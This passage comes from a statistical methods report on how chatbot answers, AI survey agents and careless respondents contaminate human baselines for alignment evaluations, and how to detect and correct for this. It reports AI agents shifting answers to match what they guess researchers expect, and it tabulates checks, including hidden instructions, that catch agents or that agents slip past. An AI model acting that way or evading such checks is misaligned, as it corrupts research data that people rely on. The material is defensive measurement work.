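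Researchers have found that LLM answers vary less than human ones in some settings but not all. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which synthetic samples matched human averages but varied too little. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) found that models simulating answers to a survey of security professionals gave less varied answers and tended to choose middle options. But *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who put census questions to 43 models and found that the models' answers were spread more evenly across the options than people's.

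The spread also depends on the question. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) had an AI agent answer surveys under 300 randomly drawn personas. On a seven-point scale of "need for chaos", the agent's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2, because the underlying model always refused to endorse some of the statements. On a five-point scale of how much people enjoy thinking, the standard deviation was 1.33, which is wide for so short a scale. The distortion of weights is therefore likely to be largest on questions where one answer is socially undesirable, as is the case for many questions in alignment evaluations.

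Contamination can also make a panel look more precise than it is by inflating the count of independent respondents. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 40.8% of the MTurk participants came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together. Fifty answers from one operator with one chatbot carry much less information than answers from fifty people, but both sets count as fifty independent answers in the usual variance formula.

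A random-effects model largely removes the distortion of weights, as does weighting panels by their number of respondents, but neither corrects the mean.

### Experiments and surveys that show the shift

The clearest evidence that AI answers pull a human baseline toward the model comes from a text-labelling experiment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators on Prolific, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators worked mainly with 200 excerpts from group conversations about the pandemic and vaccine decisions, held in New York in 2022. They marked which of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people judged every excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three chose it.

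A control group worked without suggestions. The other groups saw labels suggested by an LLM, shown as a plain list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options in the form. In the control group, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81–87% in the groups that saw those suggestions. Unanimous agreement with a suggestion rose from 8% to 28–38%.

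Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority label from unaided annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama model likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The topics that annotators identified also changed. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

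These annotators spent no less time per excerpt than the control group and failed comprehension questions about as often, so they were not just clicking through. Some of the change may be an improvement, since an annotator choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. But the resulting labels are still unsuitable as a human baseline for the model that made the suggestions.

The experiment measures the influence of suggestions that the researchers showed openly to every annotator in the assisted groups. It does not measure how many people would covertly consult a chatbot on their own, or how closely they would follow it. Someone who uses a chatbot to save effort might copy its answer outright, whereas these annotators still had to judge each label.

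Majority voting may have magnified the effect. Suppose 40% of unaided people would apply a certain label. With five independent annotators, the label wins a majority 32% of the time. If a chatbot supplies 30% of the answers and always applies the label, the label's share of individual answers rises to 58%, but its chance of winning a majority doubles to 65%. For labels that few people would choose, voting instead reduces the effect of a small amount of contamination. An evaluator whose baseline consists of majority labels should therefore apply the contamination equation to the individual answers, before any voting.

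A small number of synthetic responses can reverse the result of a close opinion poll. Westwood calculated how many responses programmed to favour one candidate would have reversed the reported lead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, and 10 to 52 synthetic responses would have been enough, or roughly 0.6% to 3% of a sample. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. Each response added for the trailing candidate cancels one response of the lead, so 16 would erase a one-point lead among 1,599 people.

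Pooling offers limited protection against this. Westwood also simulated ten polls of 1,500 people, five of them contaminated. Fewer than 30 biased responses in each of those five turned a narrow lead in the average into an apparent tie, and none of the affected polls looked like an outlier. The simulation models deliberate manipulation. It doesn't show that agents can get into managed panels, a claim Rothschild and colleagues dispute. An alignment evaluation also seldom depends on which of two answers is one point ahead. A shift of one to three points matters for a strict test of whether a model matches people, but not for a gap of 40 points.

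An agent can shift results without being told to. In a survey experiment on military strikes, 50% of people supported a US strike on a non-democracy, and 41% supported one on a democracy. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, so *m* − *h* was +7 points on the first question and −18 on the second, although the questions were nearly identical. The agent usually guessed that the researchers expected less support for attacking a democracy, and its answers fitted that expectation. If such agents made up 10% of a sample, the measured gap in support between the two targets would grow from 9 points to 11.5. The human figures come from a study published in 2019, so changes in public opinion may explain some of the difference between the agent's answers and people's.

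A shifted baseline has also appeared in a real survey. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* included a question about how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk, compared with 0.86 among in-person respondents. People who failed the AI tests gave higher ratings on the whole, and removing them lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. The contamination equation implies that the 41% of MTurk respondents who failed had an average rating of about 3.9. Across all platforms combined, respondents who failed averaged 2.47, so the contaminated mean *m* can differ considerably from panel to panel. This question is unusual, though, because people who use AI on surveys may sincerely think it is acceptable.

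### Model answers or careless clicking

In other data, it is unclear whether a shift comes from models. *A Penny for Your Prompts* surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. It flagged respondents as likely LLM users if they copied questions and pasted in outside text, or if they admitted using an LLM. Flagged respondents answered six of the nine closed opinion questions significantly differently from the rest. They more often said they had flown a drone or seen a delivery drone. They were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and with companies combining data about them. They were also less in favour of strict data rules for both public and private spaces.

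The researchers could not tell whether these answers came from the models or from careless clicking. The flagged respondents had pasted text into the open questions, but there was no record of how they chose their answers to the closed ones. Only 67.4% of them answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. This suggests carelessness, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got the question right when the researchers tried them. The content of the answers also suggests carelessness, since a cautious chatbot seems unlikely to welcome cameras in bedrooms, while a person who agrees with everything would.

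In this comparison, 41 of the 46 flagged respondents were on MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific. The differences on the six questions may therefore reflect the platforms' different populations as much as any use of LLMs, so the data don't give a reliable estimate of *m* for LLM answers.

When the researchers in the same study disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, 29.4% of responses were of low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. Blocking pasting may therefore change the direction of contamination instead of reducing it, by replacing answers that lean toward a model's with answers that lean in another direction.

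### When the direction is not toward the model

If the contaminated answers do not match the tested model's, the measured gap becomes

*t* − *y* = (*t* − *h*) − ε(*m* − *h*)

The gap between the model and the measured baseline shrinks if the rate among contaminated answers, *m*, lies on the model's side of the human rate, *h*, unless the baseline shifts so far past the model's rate that the gap is no smaller. The gap grows if *m* lies on the other side. A measured difference therefore no longer shows that a true one exists. If a model and people both accept an action 40% of the time, but 30% of the panel's answers come from sources that accept it 80% of the time, the panel's rate rises to 52% and the model appears 12 points less accepting than people.

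Random clicking pulls the average toward the midpoint of the scale. Someone who picks each of seven options equally often has an average rating of 4, and someone who clicks at random on a yes/no question says yes half the time. This can narrow or widen the gap between people and a model. If 80% of the model's answers and 40% of people's are yes, random clicks raise the human figure and narrow the gap. If 60% of people's answers are yes, a sample in which 20% of responses are random clicks gives 58%, and the gap grows from 20 to 22 points. The effect also depends on how an evaluator summarises the answers. If acceptance means a rating from 5 to 7, random clicks count as acceptance three times in seven, or 43% of the time, so they hardly change a human figure of 40%.

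Many careless respondents, however, favour positive answers instead of clicking at random. Pew Research Center's *Bogus respondents bias poll results, not merely add noise* (2020) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 35% to 31% when the 7% of respondents who were bogus were removed from a crowdsourced sample. By the contamination equation, those respondents must have approved of him nearly 90% of the time. They were also unusually likely to approve of the 2010 health care law, a combination of views that was rare among genuine respondents. Results hardly changed for questions without a positive option, such as which party people trusted more on the economy. These findings contradict Westwood's claim that simple bots and inattentive people merely add noise, unlike AI agents, whose errors are systematic.

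Mercer found a similar pattern in a survey of 11,114 people in November 2024. Before any screening, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of which asked about things few people have done. Inattentive respondents also tended to choose options near the top of a list, and bogus ones tended to say they had voted for the winner of the election.

Respondents who agree with everything push the human figure up on a question about whether an action is acceptable. If the tested model is more permissive than people, this moves the human figure toward the model's, just as contamination by the model would. If the model is stricter, the gap widens. An evaluator can limit the problem by asking a random half of each panel whether the action is acceptable and the other half whether it is unacceptable. Respondents who agree with everything then average 50% acceptance, the same as random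 clicking. This does not help against LLM answers, because a chatbot that reads the question will mostly give the same verdict under both wordings.

Respondents may also use a different model from the one being tested. Suppose 40% of people accept an action, the tested model accepts it 80% of the time, and the respondents' chatbot accepts it 60% of the time. If 30% of the answers come from the chatbot, the measured gap between people and the tested model shrinks from 40 points to 34. It would shrink to 28 if those answers came from the tested model. If the chatbot accepts the action only 20% of the time, the gap grows to 46. Contamination can also distort rankings of models. Suppose half of all people accept an action, one model accepts it 80% of the time and another 20%, so both are equally far from people. If 20% of the panel's answers come from the first model, its measured gap is 24 points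 and the other model's is 36, so the first model wrongly appears closer to people.

There is some evidence that different models lean in the same direction. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the F1 score was 0.62, higher than either model achieved against unaided people. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that models shift toward socially desirable answers on sensitive topics. Models from different companies could well share that tendency. But *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* found low agreement between models, and *Probable but Not Valid* notes that the bias of LLM answers to an international values survey changed from topic to topic. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that LLM answers lean toward the tested model on moral and other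 sensitive questions, but an evaluator should check this for each question. They can do this with little effort by putting every question to several popular chatbots, in the survey's own wording, before collecting any human answers.

Most panels will contain several kinds of contamination at once. Each kind adds an error equal to its share of responses multiplied by the difference between its average answer and *h*. For example, a direct panel might ask a yes/no question to which 40% of unaided people say yes. If 7% of respondents click at random and another 3% copy answers from a chatbot that says yes 80% of the time, the random clicks raise the panel's figure by 0.7 points and the chatbot answers raise it by 1.2. The chatbot users cause most of the error even though there are fewer than half as many of them as random clickers.

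## Estimating the contaminated share of each panel

The prior ranges set from platform and task are wide. For a closed question on Prolific, the contaminated share ε could be from 3% to 15%. An evaluator can narrow that range with tests inside the survey that flag suspect respondents. The panel's flag rate, *f*, is the share of respondents a test flags. Every test misses some contaminated responses and flags some genuine ones, so estimating ε from *f* also requires the test's sensitivity (the share of contaminated responses it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of genuine responses it flags).

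### Pasted text, keystrokes and self-reports

The easiest test is a script in the survey page that records typing and pasting. Someone who submits a long answer after pressing only a few keys probably didn't write it there. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used such a script on 928 Prolific participants in three studies, flagging anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed what they submitted. About 9% of participants gave answers consistent with AI help or some other outsourcing, despite measures to deter it.

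These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest. If such respondents made up 9% of a sample, they would raise the human average on a test of ability by up to 0.14 standard deviations. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, and their answers to questionnaire scales were less consistent. In the researchers' simulations, this much undetected cheating shrank measured effects by 10% and raised the required sample size by up to 30%.

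A single paste is weak evidence of language model use, since 31% of the responses in *A Penny for Your Prompts* included some copying or pasting. The study therefore flagged a response only if the respondent copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from outside the survey, or made one paste for every open question. Even this rule can flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor. Missing keystroke data is also suspicious. When the researchers disabled pasting on MTurk, 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, while every response in the other conditions had some.

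Keystroke logs cannot show whether someone read a chatbot's opinion before clicking a rating. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that data look human when such a consultation shapes the response. Also, a respondent with suspicious logs may have answered a given rating item without help, so ε for that item can be lower than the share of respondents with suspicious logs.

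Asking respondents whether they used AI adds little on Prolific, where none of the 150 participants in *A Penny for Your Prompts* admitted it. On MTurk, 38.8% did, but the paste rule had already flagged most of them. The question is still worth including because a false admission does little harm. Someone who wrongly claims to have used AI is probably not paying attention and belongs in ε anyway. In a survey of software developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that five of 583 submissions came from automated respondents that identified themselves as such.

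### Checks on the browser and on perception

Many AI agents type their answers, so paste logs don't detect them. A browser-environment check tests for traces of automation in the respondent's session. Prolific's check made no errors in the pilot test that Retraction Watch described, but that test included only 124 people, so the true false-positive rate could still be almost 3%. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found detection rates of 1% or less outside MTurk, and false positives alone could explain rates that low.

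Different checks also catch different agents. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each in early 2026. The table shows how often seven of the checks caught them.

| Check | Share of 360 runs caught | Agents caught every time | Agents never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox invisible to people | 59% | 1 | 0 |
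| Hidden instruction to insert planted text | 56% | 5 | 4 |
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores sessions for automation | 34% | 2 | 3 |
| Paste logging | 22% | 2 | 7 |
| Picture that only resembles a visual illusion | 14% | 0 | 2 |
| Question about AI use | 6% | 0 | 6 |
| Cloudflare's filter for automated traffic | 0% | 0 | 9 |

The hidden instruction, reCAPTCHA and paste logging together caught all 360 runs. This supports combining checks, although a winning combination is easy to pick in hindsight, and newer agents may pass all three. False positives also add up. If three checks each wrongly flag a different 1% of people, together they wrongly flag 3%.

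Perceptual tests rely on something people see easily and models do not. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (Bleeker and Gotsch, 2025) describes a test in which a number and its background consist of the same random black and white pixels. A single frame looks like noise, but the number becomes visible when it and the background move differently. Of 182 managers recruited through Prolific, 181 entered the right number, in 10.7 seconds on average. All 27 students who took the test in a supervised laboratory also passed. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all ten attempts, and explaining the trick to them didn't help.

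Both of those models are now out of date, and Bleeker and Gotsch acknowledge that a specialised algorithm might solve the test. They also advise warning people with photosensitive epilepsy. People with poor vision may fail the test, which would raise the false-positive rate. The test cannot catch an LLM-assisted respondent, who reads the number and then returns to the chatbot. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* proposes a wider set of such questions, based on known weaknesses of models that process images.

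### Text detectors and similar answers

Commercial and academic text detectors estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a passage. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) introduces ASURRE, a benchmark for testing these detectors on survey answers. It uses three surveys from before 2020, of PhD students, academic researchers and technology workers, so the original answers are all human. The benchmark adds three kinds of AI answers: a model polished a person's own answer, a model wrote an answer from the question alone, or a model wrote a portrait of a real respondent and an agent completed the whole survey in that role.

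The benchmark measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random AI response gets a more suspicious score than a random human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. On answers written from the question alone, the best of six detectors reached 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the survey. On polished answers, the best AUROCs were 0.64 to 0.74. Against the persona-based agents, the best detector in each setting averaged only 0.61.

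Wang and colleagues did better by looking at each respondent's answers together. They combined four cues: the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely answers resemble their questions, and how many questions the respondent answered. Real people skip more optional questions, and their answers vary more in length. With only five verified human responses for comparison, the combined cues raised the average AUROC by 0.14, to 0.75. With a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, the method caught 28% of the agents' responses, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors. It needs several open-ended questions, and halving their number lowered the AUROC to 0.66. These agents were arguably harder to spot than most, since each imitated a real respondent whose answers the model had read.

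Text is still a better signal than most. In their experiment with nine agents, Rilla and colleagues found that the agents' averages differed from people's far more in open text than in timing or ratings, so it makes sense to include an open question even in a survey that otherwise consists of ratings. Human readers can help but also make mistakes. Two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* considered 11 flagged respondents genuine and suspected six others whom the paste rule and self-reports had cleared.

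Another indicator is how much respondents' answers resemble each other. In the same study, answers to one open question had an average similarity in meaning of 0.54 among flagged respondents and 0.35 among the rest, on a measure that equals 1 for identical texts. Similarity can reveal one operator with many accounts, or several people who use the same chatbot. It misses a lone chatbot user whose answer is unlike the others, and it is useless for short answers, which are often alike even among unflagged respondents. About two thirds of them, for example, said a red ball was round or a circle.

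### The dispute over response times

In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected bots because of the distribution of response times and how each response time related to earlier ones. In his reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov relied on a comparison with a similar task done offline, and also argued that developing a bot for one particular task would not be worthwhile.

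The original team abandoned their markers, but in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* they answered the economic argument with videos of bots completing three standard experiments. They had created the bots through prompting alone. Chetverikov seems right that odd response times do not prove a bot took part, but building one has become easy, as his critics say.

Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues, in *Of Bots and Men*, had an agent complete a reading experiment, and its average speed and accuracy were close to people's. A classifier trained only on human data caught every agent but had a precision of 0.35, so about two of every three participants it flagged were people. Adding a second classifier, trained on both humans and agents, removed these errors. When the researchers told the agent to imitate the human patterns, the system still caught 90% of agents. These results are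 encouraging for laboratory tasks with hundreds of timed responses, but a short survey records far fewer.

Total completion time is a poor sign of AI use. Flagged respondents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* took longer than the others (a median of 607 seconds against 372), though the difference was not statistically significant. The nine agents' median times ranged from 69 to 627 seconds. A minimum time still helps screen out people who click through without reading.

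### From flag rate to contaminated share

A panel's flags come from two sources. If *S* is the test's sensitivity and *F* its false-positive rate, the expected flag rate is

*f* = *S*ε + *F*(1 − ε)

Solving for ε gives

ε = (*f* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its properties. Suppose a test catches 70% of contaminated responses and wrongly flags 3% of genuine ones. If it flags 23.1% of a panel, the estimated contaminated share is ε = (0.231 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03) = 0.30.

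In practice *S* and *F* are estimates too. An evaluator can measure *S* on *n*ₐ planted AI responses and *F* on *n*ₕ verified people. For a panel of *n* respondents, the variance of the estimated ε is then about

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + ε²*S*(1 − *S*)/*n*ₐ + (1 − ε)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*ₕ ] / (*S* − *F*)²

The next table applies this to the six-panel example, assuming 100 planted responses and 200 verified people.

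| Panel | True ε | Expected flag rate | Standard error of estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.3% | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 5% | 6.4% | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 10% | 9.7% | 2.6 points |
| 4 | 30% | 23.1% | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 40% | 29.8% | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 60% | 43.2% | 5.3 points |

For panel 4, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 37%. If *S* and *F* were known exactly, the standard error would be 2.8 points instead of 3.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate in panel 1 and from the sensitivity in panel 6. An evaluator who expects mostly clean panels should therefore recruit more verified people, and one who expects heavy contamination should plant more AI responses.

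Errors in *S* and *F* affect all six panels and do not average out. If the true false-positive rate is 5% but the calculation uses 3%, the estimate for panel 1 is about 5% instead of 2%, and every other panel's estimate is also too high. It is risky to use a false-positive rate from another study instead of doing one's own calibration. Even the 2.4% in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* came from people tested in person.

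The correction can also give impossible results, such as an ε of −1.5% when the test flags only 2% of a panel. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that negative estimates are common and that analysts often treat the two error rates as certain. The test used in a study of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County had wrongly flagged three of 371 uninfected samples. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) recalculated the study's results to include uncertainty in the error rates, and all but one of the methods it tried gave an interval that included zero infections.

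The variance formula relies on a normal approximation, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the resulting intervals perform poorly. Simulation is safer, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it when correcting an AI classifier's count of similar review comments. The researchers drew new values of the flag rate and both error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction to each set, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A Bayesian model can combine the flags with the platform's prior range, and it also rules out negative shares.

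### When a new kind of agent appears

A test's sensitivity is an average over the kinds of contamination in the panel, so it changes when the mix changes. Suppose ε in panel 4 stays at 30%, but a new agent now produces half of the contaminated responses and the test catches it only 10% of the time. Average sensitivity falls from 70% to 40%, and the flag rate falls from 23.1% to 14.1%. An evaluator who still assumes 70% sensitivity would estimate ε at 17% and conclude that the panel had become cleaner. The evaluator could not detect this error from the flag rate alone.

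The nine-agent experiment shows how large such changes can be. An evaluator who calibrated paste logging on the two agents that always pasted would have estimated its sensitivity at 100%, although it never detected the other seven. Rilla and colleagues also found that agents built entirely from freely available software cost nothing per survey beyond electricity. If that makes them more popular, the mix of agents will shift even if no agent improves.

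A test's sensitivity also differs for careless people, scripted bots and LLM-assisted respondents. Rothschild and colleagues criticise research that groups assisted people with agents, since each requires different evidence. The estimate is more stable if the evaluator tests and corrects for each kind separately, then adds the shares, counting anyone who fails several tests only once.

### Estimating the share without classifying anyone

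A test that is too weak to identify individual bots can still estimate the contaminated share of a panel, ε. At the 5% false-positive setting, the combined ASURRE cues miss almost three quarters of persona-based agents, so they are unsuitable for deciding which respondents are real. But if ε is 30%, we can estimate it from the share of respondents they flag, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, using the same calibration samples as above.

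The same calculation works for any feature that is more common in AI answers than in human ones. *A Penny for Your Prompts* asked respondents whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged respondents, 16 (35%) chose a scientist, compared with one of the 153 others (0.7%). If 11% of another panel chose a scientist, the estimated share would be (0.11 − 0.007) / (0.35 − 0.007) = 30%. This calculation doesn't require deciding which individual respondents used AI. The example is rough because the 46 were only suspected of using AI and most came from MTurk.

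Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to thousands of words at once in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, a study of peer reviews at AI conferences. They used reviews written before ChatGPT to estimate how often people use each adjective, and reviews they had an LLM write to estimate how often the LLM does. They then treated new reviews as a mixture of human and LLM text, as in the contamination equation, and estimated the AI share as the value that makes the observed sentences most probable.

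When the researchers mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, their estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true AI share. The best existing detectors were off by up to 11.2 points. For real reviews written after ChatGPT's release, the estimated AI share was between 6.5% and 16.9%, depending on the conference. Classifiers are still better at judging single texts. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a trained classifier labeled 99.7% of texts correctly, compared with 93.2% for a word-frequency method.

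Later work does not need an AI reference. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* measures how much more often certain words appear than earlier trends predict. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) turns this excess into a lower bound on the share of LLM-edited abstracts. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from before ChatGPT predicted 33%. Even if every LLM-edited abstract contained the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25% of abstracts must have been edited. The choice of words affects how tight the bound is. For Korean journal abstracts in 2026, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) obtained lower bounds of 16% from a single word and 33% from a set of words.

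Word lists also go out of date. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models tend to use "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, words that became unusually common there only in 2025. In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that the AI share of consumer complaints levelled off at about 18% in 2024. They note that the plateau may partly reflect AI text that is harder to tell from human writing, which would also make detection less sensitive.

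Surveys provide much less text than these collections do. Unflagged respondents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* wrote a median of 12 words on one open question, so 500 such respondents would supply roughly 6,000 words. Surveys from before LLMs were available are a convenient source of human reference text, and anything a detector flags in them is a false positive. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers in studies from after 2022.

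### Why agreement with the model is not evidence of contamination

It is circular to flag respondents whose answers to the target items (the questions on which the evaluator will compare people and the model) are close to the model's, because the evaluation is meant to measure how often people agree with the model. Suppose every member of a panel is genuine, 40% of them accept an action, and the model accepts it 80% of the time. If flagging removes half of the people who accept the action and nobody else, the panel's acceptance rate falls to 25% and its gap to the model grows from 40 points to 55.

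The rule also distorts the estimated share. In a clean panel where 60% of people accept the action, it would flag 30%, compared with 20% in the panel above, so a panel whose members really agree with the model more often would look more contaminated. High scores on an ability test are an equally bad indicator, because removing high scorers would also remove the most able people, even though the flagged participants in the keystroke study scored higher.

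This mistake can take less obvious forms. A check question about trust in AI would be a poor choice for a survey on AI and criminal sentencing, because trust in AI is probably related to the attitudes the survey measures. A text detector that scores people's explanations of their moral judgements would also be a poor choice, since people whose judgements match a model's may explain them in similar ways.

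### Check items and calibration

Check items should therefore be unrelated to the topic of the evaluation. A reasonable set would be keystroke logging, a perceptual test, a hidden instruction and two or three short open questions on everyday matters. Long writing tasks would encourage the chatbot use they are meant to measure. The evaluator should fix the flagging rule before looking at the target items. Wang and colleagues and *From Delegation to Action Approval* treat automated flags as a reason for human review, not automatic exclusion.

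To calibrate the rule, the evaluator gives the same survey to verified people and to AI systems, keeping both sets of responses out of the baseline. The verified people should resemble the panel in age, language and device, because the correction assumes that their false-positive rate also applies to the panel's human respondents. Wang and colleagues also recommend comparing flag rates across groups of respondents. In their data, the test flagged non-native speakers less often than native speakers, but other tests could have the opposite bias.

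The planted responses should come from several current agents, each with a range of personas, and from people asked to use a chatbot. These people may be easier to detect than respondents who use one unprompted. *A Penny for Your Prompts* began with a pilot that assigned 88 students either to use an LLM or to answer without one. Some submitted the chatbot's full, multi-paragraph answers, which made them stand out. Sensitivity measured this way is probably too high, which would make the estimated ε too low.

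The evaluator should repeat the calibration for each new round of data collection and record the sensitivity for each agent separately. If sensitivity ranges from 40% to 90% across agents, a flag rate of 23.1% with a 3% false positive rate corresponds to a contaminated share between 54% (at 40% sensitivity) and 23% (at 90%). Without evidence about which agents are in the panel, the pooling method should use that whole range.

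## Removing or downweighting suspect respondents and panels

An evaluator can delete flagged respondents before pooling, and can delete or downweight whole panels that look heavily contaminated. Neither step requires knowing what the contaminated answers were, but both usually leave some contamination behind, and deletion can remove genuine respondents with unusual views.

### What remains after removing flagged respondents

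A test with sensitivity *S* and false-positive rate *F* misses a share 1 − *S* of the contaminated responses and passes a share 1 − *F* of the genuine ones. Once the evaluator removes every flagged respondent, the contaminated share is therefore

ε′ = ε(1 − *S*) / [ε(1 − *S*) + (1 − ε)(1 − *F*)]

In the six-panel example, 30% of panel 4's responses are contaminated (ε = 30%). If the test flags 70% of contaminated responses and 3% of genuine ones, removing the flagged responses lowers the contaminated share to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.679) = 11.7%. The panel's acceptance rate falls from 52% to 44.7%, compared with 40% among unaided people. Across all six panels, the same test lowers the plain average from 49.8% to 44.4%, which removes a little over half of the error.

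Screening is less effective in more contaminated panels. It multiplies the odds of contamination, ε/(1 − ε), by the same factor in every panel, (1 − *S*)/(1 − *F*), which is 0.31 here. Contamination falls from 2% to 0.6% in panel 1, but only from 60% to 32% in panel 6, which is still more contaminated than panel 4 was before screening. To bring panel 6 down to 5%, the test would have to catch about 97% of contaminated responses.

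The contamination left after removing flagged respondents depends heavily on the test's sensitivity, which the evaluator may know only roughly. At panel 4's flag rate of 23.1%, 42% of the remaining responses would be contaminated if the test catches 40% of contaminated responses, but only 3% would be if it catches 90%.

Removing only one kind of contamination can make the baseline worse. Suppose 10% of a panel's answers come from a chatbot that accepts the action 80% of the time, and another 10% come from careless people who answer no to everything. If unaided people accept the action 40% of the time, the two errors cancel and the panel's rate is also 40%. Using a test that removes only the careless people raises the rate to 44.4%. An evaluator should therefore check which kinds of contamination a test removes, as well as how much.

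### Genuine people among the flagged

False positives cost little if the genuine people whom a test flags answer like everyone else, because removing them then only shrinks the sample. But a detector may more often flag people who write fluently, draft their answers in a word processor or use unusual browser settings. Such people may well be more at ease with AI than others are. If *h*_F is the mean answer of the wrongly flagged people, removing them shifts the human mean by

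−(*h*_F − *h*) × *F*/(1 − *F*)

Suppose 20% of genuine people have technical jobs and accept the action 60% of the time, while the rest accept it 35% of the time, so *h* is 40%. A test that flags 11% of the technical group and 1% of the others has a false-positive rate of 3%, and screening with it lowers the human mean to 39.6%. A stricter test that flags 40% of the technical group and 10% of the others has a false-positive rate of 16% and lowers the mean to 38.6%.

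With *F* = 3%, the shift can't exceed 1.9 points in this direction, even if every wrongly flagged person accepted the action. With *F* = 16%, it could reach 11.4 points. A low false-positive rate is therefore worth some loss of sensitivity, especially on questions about technology. If an outside source shows that technical workers make up 20% of the population, an evaluator can also weight the remaining respondents to match that share. The panel's own unscreened figure is a poor target because it includes occupations reported by bots.

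*Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) describes a method that learns which answers usually go together and gives a high suspicion score to respondents who break the pattern. A sincere person with a rare combination of views can therefore score high, while a chatbot with conventional views probably won't. The paper proposes that a human review the respondents with the highest scores, so that cleaning does not make the sample artificially uniform. Its workflow flags a fixed percentage of respondents, even in a completely clean panel, so the flag rate can't be used to estimate ε.

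### Estimating the human mean without classifying respondents

Screening requires judging every respondent. In *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, Kim (2026) proposes ExHuber, a method that estimates the mean answer of attentive respondents without deciding who they are.

ExHuber starts from Huber's contamination equation. Let *p*ₖ(θ) be the probability that an engaged person gives answer *k*, according to a model with unknown parameters θ, and let *q*ₖ be the probability that a contaminated response does. The analyst doesn't know ε or the *q*ₖ and gives each a prior distribution. For ε this is a Beta distribution, whose mean can come from comparable surveys. For the *q*ₖ it is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of shares that add up to one. Its settings express whether the analyst expects contaminated responses to pile up on a few answers or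 to spread over all of them. If *N*ₖ respondents gave answer *k*, the marginal likelihood of θ is

*L*(θ) = ∫∫ ∏ₖ [(1 − ε)*p*ₖ(θ) + ε*q*ₖ]^(*N*ₖ) π(*q*) π(ε) d*q* dε

where π(*q*) and π(ε) are the two priors. This amounts to going through every way of splitting the respondents at each answer into engaged and contaminated, and adding up the probabilities of all the splits. Kim derives an exact sum for the integral and an algorithm that computes it in about five milliseconds for 500 respondents.

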